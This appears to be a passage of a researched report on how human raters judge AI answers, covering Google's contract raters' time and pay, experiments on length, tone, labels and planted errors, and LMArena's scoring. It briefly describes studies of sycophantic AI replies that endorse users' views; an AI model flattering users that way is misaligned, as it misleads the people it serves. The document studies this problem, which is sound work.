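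These results suggest that motivation can improve AI ratings only so far. An involved student could see without special effort that more anxiety was bad, but had to think of a rival explanation to see that tutorials might have raised the grades. Similarly, an annotator with a strong reason to be careful may notice that an AI answer recommends something unpleasant or irrelevant, but still miss that its evidence does not support its conclusion. Training annotators to ask specific questions, such as whether anything else could explain a result, might help more than raising the stakes. The Nijmegen judges used a list of such questions to find the flaws in the original arguments.

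### Predictions for people who rate AI answers

There is reasonable evidence that motivated people respond more to argument quality when researchers raise the stakes and the flaws are easy to recognise. The 2017 replication supports the same prediction for people who enjoy thinking, but the effect is small. The experiments give little reason to expect that motivation alone is enough for people to notice flaws in the link between evidence and conclusion, which are common in plausible but wrong AI answers.

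The prediction that unmotivated people rely more on cues depends heavily on the cues being easy to notice. Length, headings and bold type are, since a rater can see them before reading a word. For these cues, the ELM, the HSM and the unimodel make the same prediction, so a developer has reason to worry about hurried raters whichever model is right. The models' predictions can differ for features that take effort to notice, as in the right-hand column below.

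| Feature of an AI answer | Easy to notice | Takes effort to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful evidence of accuracy | A correct one-line answer to a simple sum | A derivation whose every step holds |
| Poor evidence of accuracy | Headings and length | A page of impressive references that the rater cannot check |

On the unimodel's account, hurried raters would respond mainly to information that is easy to process, so they could do well on simple questions without effort. Careful raters would respond more to information that is hard to process, including references. A diligent annotator who reads every title in a list of invented studies may be more impressed by the list than one who skips to the end. A study that compared only the effects of headings and subtle errors would miss this, because its cue would always be easy to process and its evidence always hard.

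## Contract raters of Google's chatbots: time, pay and subject knowledge

How companies organise the work largely determines whether paid annotators rush or work on subjects they don't understand. Journalists have reported on this in some detail for the raters of Google's chatbot, first called Bard and now Gemini. These raters work for suppliers that Google pays, such as Appen, Accenture and GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi.

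Most of the evidence comes from the workers, who usually spoke anonymously. Journalists have also seen some of their written instructions, and Google has disputed a few points and explained others. These sources can show whether raters worked in conditions like those in which people in the laboratory relied on cues, but none measured how the raters judged. Testing whether they also relied on cues requires experiments with ratings, such as comparisons of crowd workers with experts.

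### Short tasks and unfamiliar subjects

In early 2023, some contractors who had been judging Google's search results began comparing chatbot answers instead, choosing the better of two answers to a user's question. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarises a report by the news site Insider, gives the time for a task as 60 seconds to several minutes. One rater described the problem to Insider as "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". Some said they ended up guessing, especially on technical subjects, because they had no time to find out which answer was right.

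Alba (2023) reported in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that documents Bloomberg saw that summer contained deadlines as short as three minutes. Six contractors said their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex over the previous year. They had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without any particular expertise. Contractors said pay could be as low as $14 an hour.

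According to the same documents, raters had to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but only on the basis of "your current knowledge or quick web search". Rating an answer's helpfulness did not require "a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed this as a minor error for someone who had asked who Jackson was.

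That seems reasonable, but it makes carelessness harder to infer from raters' verdicts. A rater who gave that answer a high mark for helpfulness might have missed the wrong date, or might have noticed it and followed the guidelines.

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters had instructions to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a report by TechCrunch, which had seen new internal guidance. Under this guidance, raters should no longer skip such prompts, but should "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could apparently still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it involved harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was meant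 to pass the task to someone better qualified.

How much the new rule matters depends on what the rater has to score. A rater who knows no calculus can't follow a derivation, but can see whether the steps are numbered and the tone is friendly, and so can score those things fairly. If the rater must also choose the better answer overall, presentation will probably decide the choice. Google could use the note to give that choice less weight, but the reports don't establish whether it did.

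In September 2025, the Guardian reported that a timer for rating tasks had been cut from 30 minutes to 15, and that GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour. Tangermann, summarising the same investigation in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, writes that raters without special expertise were checking answers on architecture, astrophysics and medicine. One had worked on a task about chemotherapy for bladder cancer while under pressure to go faster.

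### How much checking fits into the time

Adults read English non-fiction at around 240 words a minute, so a rater needs a little over four minutes to read two 500-word answers, before checking either. The table applies this reading speed to the time limits in the 2023 and 2025 reports. It also includes a five-minute limit that a contract worker on Google projects described in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity.

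| Time for the task | Where the figure comes from | Left after reading two 500-word answers | Longest answers a rater could read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Raters, through Insider | None (3.2 minutes short) | 120 words each |
| 3 minutes | Documents seen by Bloomberg | None (1.2 minutes short) | 360 words each |
| 5 minutes | A worker, in AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 0.8 minutes | 600 words each |
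| 15 minutes | The Guardian | 10.8 minutes | 1,800 words each |
| 30 minutes | The Guardian | 25.8 minutes | 3,600 words each |

On these assumptions, halving the timer from 30 minutes to 15 cut the time left for checking by 58 per cent, because the reading took just as long. The real loss would be somewhat larger, since raters must also read the question, fill in the scores and sometimes explain them.

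The shortest limits may have applied to shorter answers. Two 150-word answers take 75 seconds to read, which would leave nearly two minutes of a three-minute task. The limits also come from different projects and suppliers, so the table doesn't show that Google's raters had more time in 2025 than in 2023. The five-minute figure, for instance, comes from interviews held in the same year as the Guardian's report.

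Eleven minutes is plenty of time to check how many pandas live in zoos, but it may be far too little for a layperson to work out whether a chemotherapy regimen suits a particular stage of bladder cancer. An oncologist might see a mistake in seconds without looking anything up. Time and knowledge both contribute to ability, and here raters with less of one need more of the other. The December 2024 instruction and a shorter timer could therefore do more harm together than either would alone.

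The union study suggests that the problem extends beyond a few raters, though it can't establish how common it is. Between April and July 2025, the researchers surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Sixty-nine per cent had a target time for each task, and more than half of those, or at least 35 per cent of everyone surveyed, said the target was often too short to do the task accurately. The researchers recruited people through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted those with complaints. The respondents worked for 28 suppliers, and not all of the respondents rated chatbots or worked for Google.

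More than 60 per cent of the workers at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because the target left them too little time. Raters who are short of time can avoid giving a hurried verdict if they are allowed to decline the task, but GlobalLogic's raters seem to have lost some of that freedom in December 2024.

Forty-six per cent of respondents said that, at least several times a week, they received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. The study's headline figure, that 87 per cent "regularly" received such tasks, is less informative because it includes people who said this happened about once a month. The individual answers also add up to only 83 per cent.

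### Reasons to be careful and reasons to be quick

A time limit mainly reduces raters' ability, but it can also reduce their motivation if they aren't paid for the extra time. A worker at the supplier Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company paid only for the estimated time, even when a task took longer. A rater on $14 an hour who spent ten minutes on a task estimated at five would then earn $7 an hour. Such a rater may be able to check another claim and want to, but still decide that it isn't worth the unpaid time.

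Low pay alone is weaker evidence of low motivation. None of the reports compares the work of better- and worse-paid raters, and someone who badly needs a $16-an-hour job may work very carefully to keep it.

Raters do not know what happens to their work, and this fits the low-importance conditions of the laboratory more closely. Contractors told Alba that they did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went. A GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian much the same two years later. In the answering-machine experiment, the researchers told some participants that their judgments were unimportant. Nobody seems to have told Google's raters this, but they had little evidence that their judgments mattered.

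A task can also matter to a rater for other reasons. The rater who handled bladder-cancer treatments said, "I pictured a person sitting in their car" who had just received the diagnosis and was looking up the material she was editing. She was highly motivated to get it right but had low ability to judge it, so she might still have had to rely on surface cues.

Employers also check raters' work. A GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to be 97 per cent accurate, using guidance that did not cover many of the answers they saw. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) also reported a 97 per cent target for content moderators at GlobalLogic. A Telus worker described weekly scores based on quality-control tasks. In the survey, only 14 per cent of workers thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear.

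Checks like these should make raters more careful, but their effect on accuracy depends on who decides which ratings are correct. Raters have a reason to look for errors if that person has more time and knowledge than they do, but if it is another hurried generalist, they have a reason to predict what that person would prefer, which may well be the longer or neater answer. A former worker at Outlier, another training platform, said that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down work by someone who had it.

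Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, told Alba that an automated system also flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. A worker at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, said that the man in charge of rating projects for Google warned those at a meeting that they would lose their jobs if they did not work faster.

The threat of dismissal could therefore encourage either careful work or fast work. It has less effect if workers think that neither will protect their jobs. Fraizer reported that GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of people in early 2025, and Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, citing Wired, reported that more than 200 were dismissed in a further round. Workers linked some of the dismissals to complaints about pay and to union organising. One interviewee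 with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people lost their jobs at random, however good their work was.

### Raters with higher degrees

From 2023, GlobalLogic also hired "super raters", most of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. They earned $20 an hour or more, while generalist raters started at $16, but Fraizer reported that the two groups did the same kind of work. Ricardo Levario, a former elementary school teacher and one of the first super raters, found that grading and rewriting AI answers drew on classroom experience.

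Years of study probably make people better at reading closely and checking sources, but help less with recognising a wrong drug dose or a misquoted statute, unless the degree is in medicine or law. A doctorate is therefore most useful when the employer matches tasks to raters' subjects, which the interviewee with a PhD said rarely happened. The company had recruited experts in areas of biology, but apart from one task they did the same work as people without doctorates.

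GlobalLogic may not be typical of Google's suppliers either. It employed about 1,400 raters in the spring of 2025. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic's raters would be about an eighth of that total.

### What Google says about the ratings

Google has given much the same reply each time. In 2023, it told Alba that ratings do not "directly impact the output of our models" and that it has many other ways to promote accuracy. It added that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. After the report about skipping prompts, a spokesperson repeated that raters assess style and format as well as content. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes the statement,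 which calls the ratings "in aggregate" "a helpful data point" for measuring how well Google's systems work. Google's reply to the Guardian in 2025 was similar.

Google's explanation is a good reason not to treat every rating as a judgment of accuracy. But raters' instructions in the 2023 guidelines also included looking for inaccurate content, so accuracy was part of at least some tasks.

The word "directly" leaves open an indirect influence. Suppose that Google tests two versions of Gemini and raters prefer the one that writes longer answers. If Google releases that version partly because of the ratings, users will get longer answers even though the model was never trained on those ratings. Google's statements neither describe nor exclude such a use. Some of the contractors' other work was closer to training. Levario, for example, drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

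Google has disputed less of what workers say about their conditions. It denied the automatic flagging but otherwise referred questions about pay, hours and tasks to the suppliers, which legally employ the workers. Appen did not answer Alba's questions, and GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer.

### Specialists and written criteria in 2026

By 2026, AI companies had also paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for good work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site about people whose new job is teaching AI to replace them, attributes this to the limits of simple ratings. Chatbots trained on people's scores had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional use. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement,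 so the companies needed written standards for that kind of work.

The feature follows Katya (a pseudonym), a content marketer who lost her work to AI and joined a project run by Mercor, a company that supplies training data. She and several hundred others wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of criteria that defined that answer. One task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

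First impressions have less influence when raters write criteria than when they choose between two answers. A lawyer might specify that a good answer must give the correct notice period for ending a tenancy. Anyone applying that criterion has to check the notice period, however neat the answer is. But a mistake in the criteria affects every answer scored with them. If the lawyer also asked for at least five examples, the criteria would favour long answers.

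The older kind of work has continued alongside this one. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days. Her next was to evaluate a chatbot's conversations with users against set criteria, including how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. She started on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep, afraid that this project would be cancelled too. That fear gave her a strong reason to work, but tired people are less able to judge carefully.

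Advertised pay for specialists is far higher than what Google's raters reported. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and $120 for a software engineer. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more but calls even this work precarious.

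These figures may not be typical. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertise to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the medians for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. What people earn also depends on how much paid work they get.

Nobody appears to have measured what share of all rating work specialists do. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, but this figure counts people, not hours or judgments, and covers only one platform, which also recruits for academic studies. There is no total to compare with Mercor's figure of about 30,000 professionals a week. Demand for specialists has clearly grown, but it is unclear whether they have replaced generalists.

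Specialists have also faced time limits on longer tasks. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a worker recruited in 2024 for a programme aimed at postgraduates describes a timer of up to three hours for tasks that included finding an image, writing questions about it and composing ideal answers. Anyone who ran out of time could lose all pay for the task. Reviewers checked all the work, and the company could remove people whose quality or speed scores fell too low. A manager told this worker that the quality was high but the speed was a problem, because people were not supposed to use all the time available.

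Former Outlier workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about similar rules, including tasks that expired unpaid after an hour. The Spinoff's writer started on $40 an hour. Later projects paid $25 an hour for a set number of minutes and about $14 an hour after that, so a rater who took extra time to check another source earned roughly what Google's lowest-paid raters had earned in 2023.

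## Experiments with people rating AI-written answers

To test whether conditions like those of Google's raters make people rely on length or tone, researchers would have to vary a cue, the quality of the answers and the raters' motivation or ability, as the laboratory studies did. Most experiments on AI answers vary only one or two of these, so they can show that a cue sways raters or that raters miss errors, but not that a lack of time or knowledge is the reason.

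### Planted errors, short answers and bad grammar

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted flaws in answers to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of each answer, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. Some versions were correct. Others contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, or had the spelling or grammar of someone learning English. Each kind came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Some major ones were absurd, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and practise "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

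The judges were 377 paid crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the paper calls experts, and two AI models. Each judge compared two answers at a time and could declare a tie. The researchers turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time, with a tie counted as half a win. The table shows how many points lower each flawed answer was rated than the long correct answer.

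| Flaw | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| Grammatical errors | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |

All four kinds of judge rated the long correct answer highest. But crowd workers took off nearly twice as many points for brevity as for several major errors. Their ratings imply that they would prefer a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the experts.

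The experts responded about four times as strongly to major errors as the crowd workers did, as the ELM would predict if they judged more carefully. But they responded no less to length. Averaged over all six pairs of long and short versions, the short version scored 154 points lower than the long one with the experts and 93 points lower with the crowd workers. Wu and Aji, however, report that the experts were the least biased towards long answers, based on a breakdown of each group's choices by length. The two measures conflict, and the experts made only 200 comparisons, with as few as 28 for some versions, so it isn't clear which group favoured length more.

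Crowd workers' verdicts were also less decisive in general, which makes every flaw appear to matter less. Comparing the flaws within each group may therefore be fairer. Length mattered almost twice as much as major errors to crowd workers, but half as much as major errors to experts. The ELM predicts this kind of shift in relative importance.

The experiment varied a cue and the content, but it compared existing groups of raters, so something other than expertise could explain the difference. The researchers deliberately left out questions that needed specialist knowledge. A master's degree may have helped the experts read closely, or they may have tried harder. The experts took about two minutes over each comparison. Crowd workers could submit a verdict after 20 seconds, although reading two 100-word answers takes about 50 seconds.

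Crowd workers took off almost the same number of points for major errors as for minor ones. This conflicts with the suggestion from the answering-machine experiments that people who are skimming will at least catch a glaring mistake. Perhaps some workers didn't read far enough to see the major errors.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Crowd workers still rated short answers with several major errors almost as accurate (955) as short correct ones (963). Among correct answers, long ones scored higher for accuracy than short ones, by 93 points with crowd workers and 140 points with experts. In the Milwaukee experiment, by contrast, length had no significant effect on how valid people thought a message was.

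Other raters do seem to reward correct answers. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, analysed existing human preferences, including arena votes, on mathematical, logical and general reasoning questions. They found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of what people preferred. But this was not an experiment, and correct answers usually sound plausible too, so raters may have checked the reasoning or just preferred answers that sounded plausible.

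### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to change the tone of AI answers. One instruction was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable about the topic, and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with it. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowd workers from Prolific then checked the answers for errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

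| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowd workers reported fewer errors in more confident answers, but the researchers found more, so better answers can't explain the drop in reports. The last column only roughly shows how many errors the crowd workers caught, since some of their reports may have been false alarms.

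Tone may not be the whole explanation. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, so they were probably easier to check. The percentages also seem to come from only 50 to 60 answers for each tone, so the rise from 12.5 to 24.6 per cent could be partly chance. The researchers were judging answers from their own experiment, and they acknowledge that their verdicts were not strictly unbiased.

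The crowd workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is close to the shortest deadlines in the documents Bloomberg saw. They had to look for seven kinds of error in each answer in that time, which makes the missed errors less surprising. But every crowd worker who checked for errors had the same task and the same pay, so the experiment cannot show whether more time would have helped.

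In an earlier part of the study, the researchers included some answers that belonged to a different question, and raters marked these down more than 97 per cent of the time, so they were at least reading. But as in the 1981 examination experiment, the fact that people have taken in a text is poor evidence that they have evaluated its claims.

Raters also marked the answers to the wrong question as less factual, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. Their low opinion of the whole answer apparently affected how they rated particular qualities. A confident tone could similarly raise those ratings by creating a good overall impression. When a separate group gave overall scores, factual errors counted for much less than a refusal to answer.

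*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes four later studies in which raters judged answers altered in structure, jargon, length or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). All four used the same settings for the raters, so they too could measure a preference but not whether haste or inattention caused it.

### Agreement that sounds like support

Some features of an answer are hard for laypeople to notice even when they know what to look for. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied AI replies to Reddit posts about people's own troubles. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They were especially interested in endorsement, where the reply accepts the user's view of what happened and who was to blame, or heightens the emotion.

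Ninety-four American adults each read one post and its three replies. They worked through a list of nine behaviours, including three kinds of endorsement, and said which ones each reply contained. Two people with clinical training did the same for 60 of the 90 replies. A majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60 per cent) that both trained raters had found, and 86 per cent of the replies that comforted the user.

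When both trained raters agreed that a kind of endorsement was absent, the lay majority agreed with them 86 per cent of the time, so the lay raters were not guessing at random. Endorsement was also the hardest category for the trained raters, who agreed with each other only modestly (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The 60 per cent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 42 to 75 per cent.

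Lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues see this as a blind spot in preference-based evaluations, because the friend endorsed users' views more often across the full set of almost 9,000 replies. But the difference was moderate; for example, the share of replies endorsing the user's explanation of events was 13 percentage points higher for the friend. Endorsement can also be right, as when someone has been treated badly. The similar helpfulness scores therefore don't show that raters overlooked something that should have changed their verdict.

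The study varied the model's role, which changed the tone and substance of the replies together. It also compared trained and untrained people without separating the effects of training and motivation. Still, it suggests that giving raters a checklist won't fully replace training.

### A model's description against its performance

Most people who use a chatbot know which one it is. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues varied what people read about a model separately from which model they used. Their design is closer than most to the 1981 experiment because it independently measures both the source's reputation and the quality of what the source supplied.

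The participants were 162 American crowd workers. The researchers chose three GPT models and three Claude models, ranging from weak to strong in each family. Each participant first read a landing page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page could describe any of the three models in the family, regardless of which one the participant would use, so someone might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5. There were 18 combinations of described and actual model, with nine people in each. The page oversold the model for a third of participants, undersold it for another third and described it accurately for the rest.

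Every participant did three tasks with the chatbot: recreating a picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and making up funny phrases from sets of initials. The best entry in each task won $10. Participants rated the chatbot before and after the tasks, and GPT-5 scored their work.

Before using the chatbot, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and the undersold group rated it at 4.79. On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96. After the tasks, the oversold group's ratings fell and the undersold group's rose. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed without closing. That may be true, but they report only the initial averages and the direction of the changes, with no test of whether the groups still differed at the end, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the title suggests.

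One sentence in the paper's account of the procedure puts the first survey before the landing page. If that was the real order, the description can't have caused the initial gap. But the rest of the paper reads as though participants saw the page first, so the sentence may just be badly worded.

People did better work with stronger models. Each step up, from the weakest model to the middle one or from the middle to the strongest, raised scores by 0.44 standard deviations. A more flattering description raised them by 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the quality of people's work did not predict how their impressions of the chatbot changed. Work that was one standard deviation better went with a rise of 0.11 on the intelligence scale and no rise on the usefulness scale. Whether the chatbot had met expectations was a much better predictor, at about 0.5 on both scales.

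The measures make this less clear evidence than it seems that people judged the model by its reputation. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human scores of the same work, and human scorers agreed no better with one another. Such noisy scores would hide much of any real link between good work and a better impression. Also, saying that a chatbot exceeded expectations is close to saying that you now think more of it, so a strong link between those two answers is unsurprising.

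Participants' behaviour may be more revealing. In the initials task, people in the oversold group sent more messages than those in the undersold group, and shorter ones, and the phrases they submitted were about twice as close to the chatbot's wording. They may have relied on the chatbot because they thought it was good, much as readers with nothing at stake relied on *Consumer Reports*. But they had weaker models on average, because the strongest model can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold. The extra messages could have been attempts to get something usable out of a poor model.

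The experiment varied a cue and the content but not the raters' time, motivation or knowledge, since everyone had the same tasks and the same chance of a bonus. The researchers measured how often people used chatbots and how comfortable they were with them. Neither detectably changed the effect of the description, though with 162 people the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards. But in an arena, a model's reputation could affect a vote only if the voter recognised the model from its answer.

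### Labels that name a human or an AI author

Some labels reveal only what kind of author wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 exercises from an English translation. Then 556 people each judged five pairs, each with Queneau's passage and GPT-4's version, and chose which better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or science fiction.

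One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels, with Queneau's text labeled as GPT-4's and GPT-4's as Queneau's.

| Labels | Chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels raised the share who chose GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points, although the passages were the same. Among thirteen AI models that made the same comparisons, the difference was 34.3 points.

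The human label named Queneau and the translator, while the AI label named GPT-4, so people may have been responding to a literary reputation as well as to human authorship. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels only on the AI judges, whose preference for work labeled as human remained about as strong.

People who saw labels also decided faster, taking about 90 seconds compared with 116 for those who saw none. The HSM's sufficiency principle would explain this if labels made people more confident in their first impression, but the researchers did not measure confidence. The faster decisions also weren't necessarily careless.

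One exercise seems to support the idea that cues matter less when people can check the content. It used a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". The translation of Queneau's version followed the rule, while GPT-4's broke it nine times. When GPT-4's version was correctly labelled, 12 of 31 people chose it. When it appeared under Queneau's name, 6 of 33 did. The prestigious label did not help a text with a visible fault, as one would expect from the 1994 answering-machine experiment.

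But this is one exercise out of 30, and the difference between 12 and 6 could be chance. The science fiction exercise, which has no such rule, also went against the overall pattern, with GPT-4's version doing slightly worse under Queneau's name (18 of 33) than under its own (19 of 31). A proper test would compare many styles that have checkable rules with many that do not.

The experiment varied the cue alone. The pairs of passages stayed the same throughout, and nothing about the raters' time or motivation changed.

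### Varying the rater's incentives

The table sets out what each of these experiments varied.

| Experiment | Cue | Content | Rater's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | Length and grammar | Planted errors | Crowd workers and experts compared, not assigned |
| Hosking and colleagues | Tone | Changed along with tone | Same for everyone checking errors |
| Chi and colleagues | Changed along with content | Model's role | Lay and trained raters compared, not assigned |
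| Morabito and colleagues | Description of the model | Model used | Same for everyone |
| Haverals and Martin | Authorship label | Same pairs throughout | Same for everyone |

We found no experiment on written AI answers that randomly varied raters' time, pay, accountability or expertise along with both a surface cue and the quality of the answers. One may exist, but unless it is found, the central claim about hurried raters remains an inference from older experiments on other kinds of judgment. Such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly give raters either 3 or 15 minutes, pad half the answers with empty sentences and plant errors in half. Expertise is harder to assign, but researchers could give doctors either medical or legal questions.

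The closest experiment to a direct test used figures instead of prose. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check numbers that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. On each screen, workers saw a table and a suggested value and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they could decide which ones were wrong.

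The researchers randomly varied three other things. Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate tenth. Half had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The first three of the ten suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, which gave the AI a good or bad record. That record is a cue about the source, so the experiment has all the parts of a direct test. They judged the workers on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

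The bonus had no significant effect on workers' accuracy or on the number of errors they missed, although under the ELM it should have made them catch more of the wrong suggestions and rely less on the AI's record. The AI's record made no significant difference either, and allowing the three conditions to interact did not change the results in any important way.

These results are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. If workers without a bonus did not rely on the AI's record, a bonus could not make workers rely on it less. The record may have been too hard to notice, since workers seem to have had to spot the first three errors themselves before they could distrust the AI. The bonus was also small. Workers had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average, about 4 per cent of the £1.95 fee. Beck and colleagues also suggest that many workers were already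 trying as hard as they could. Some had written to say that they cared about the task.

The extra work had a clearer effect. Workers who had to enter the right value rejected fewer suggestions, as the least-effort principle predicts, and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so they were no less accurate overall. Asking annotators for an explanation only when they report a fault still calls for caution, because it makes approval the easier option.

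Slower workers were more accurate after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and experimental condition, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. The researchers did not assign how long workers spent, so neither result shows how a deadline would affect accuracy. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Their scepticism may have made them check more closely, or some other trait associated with it may have.

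The kind of error mattered far more than the bonus. Workers caught 82 per cent of suggestions with a simple slip, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 per cent when spotting the error meant applying the rules about which emissions count. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but workers had to work out how they applied to an unfamiliar table. Annotators who check an AI answer against written guidelines face the same difficulty, and a small bonus is unlikely to remove it.

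## LMArena: anonymous votes and the adjustment for style

The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a Berkeley research project run by LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. AI companies cite its rankings when they launch models, so if its voters tended to judge by appearance, that would affect how people see the whole industry.

### What a voter has at stake

A visitor can vote for one of the two answers, call it a tie, say that both are bad or keep chatting, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters are unpaid and face no penalty for a careless vote. Arena invites people in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like.

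The reveal gives people little reason to vote carefully, because clicking any of the buttons shows which models wrote the answers. Each vote also has little influence on the overall results. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) gives a total of just over two million votes by October 2024. The ELM would predict little effort here, as in the experiments on shared responsibility.

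On the other hand, voters choose their own questions, and those who need the answer have a reason to read it closely, though they differ in how well they can judge it. A programmer who asks how to fix a bug can test the answer by running the code, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together probably asked because they didn't know. A visitor who types in a riddle they have already solved doesn't need the answer, but will notice if it is wrong.

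Arena's prompts vary widely in difficulty. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found some groups of prompts as trivial as "hi", and others about game development or mathematical proofs. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, about a third of prompts count as hard and 5.5 per cent as expert-level. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers, who may know what models tend to get wrong but are mostly not doctors or lawyers.

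Since March 2026, Arena has also turned one in ten ordinary chats into a comparison between two randomly chosen models. These users came to get something done, and their questions tend to be longer and harder, but Arena found that they favoured the answer on the left. This is clearer evidence of a shortcut than a preference for length would be, because position cannot make an answer more useful. Some users may have read the left-hand answer first, found it good enough and gone back to work. Arena now corrects for the bias but did not report its size.

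### Turning votes into scores

Arena ranks models with a method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength, which is a positive number. The probability that model A beats model B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75 per cent of their battles. The odds of an A win are a to b, or 3 to 1. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference. If βA and βB are the logarithms of the two strengths, then

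log odds that A wins = βA − βB

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

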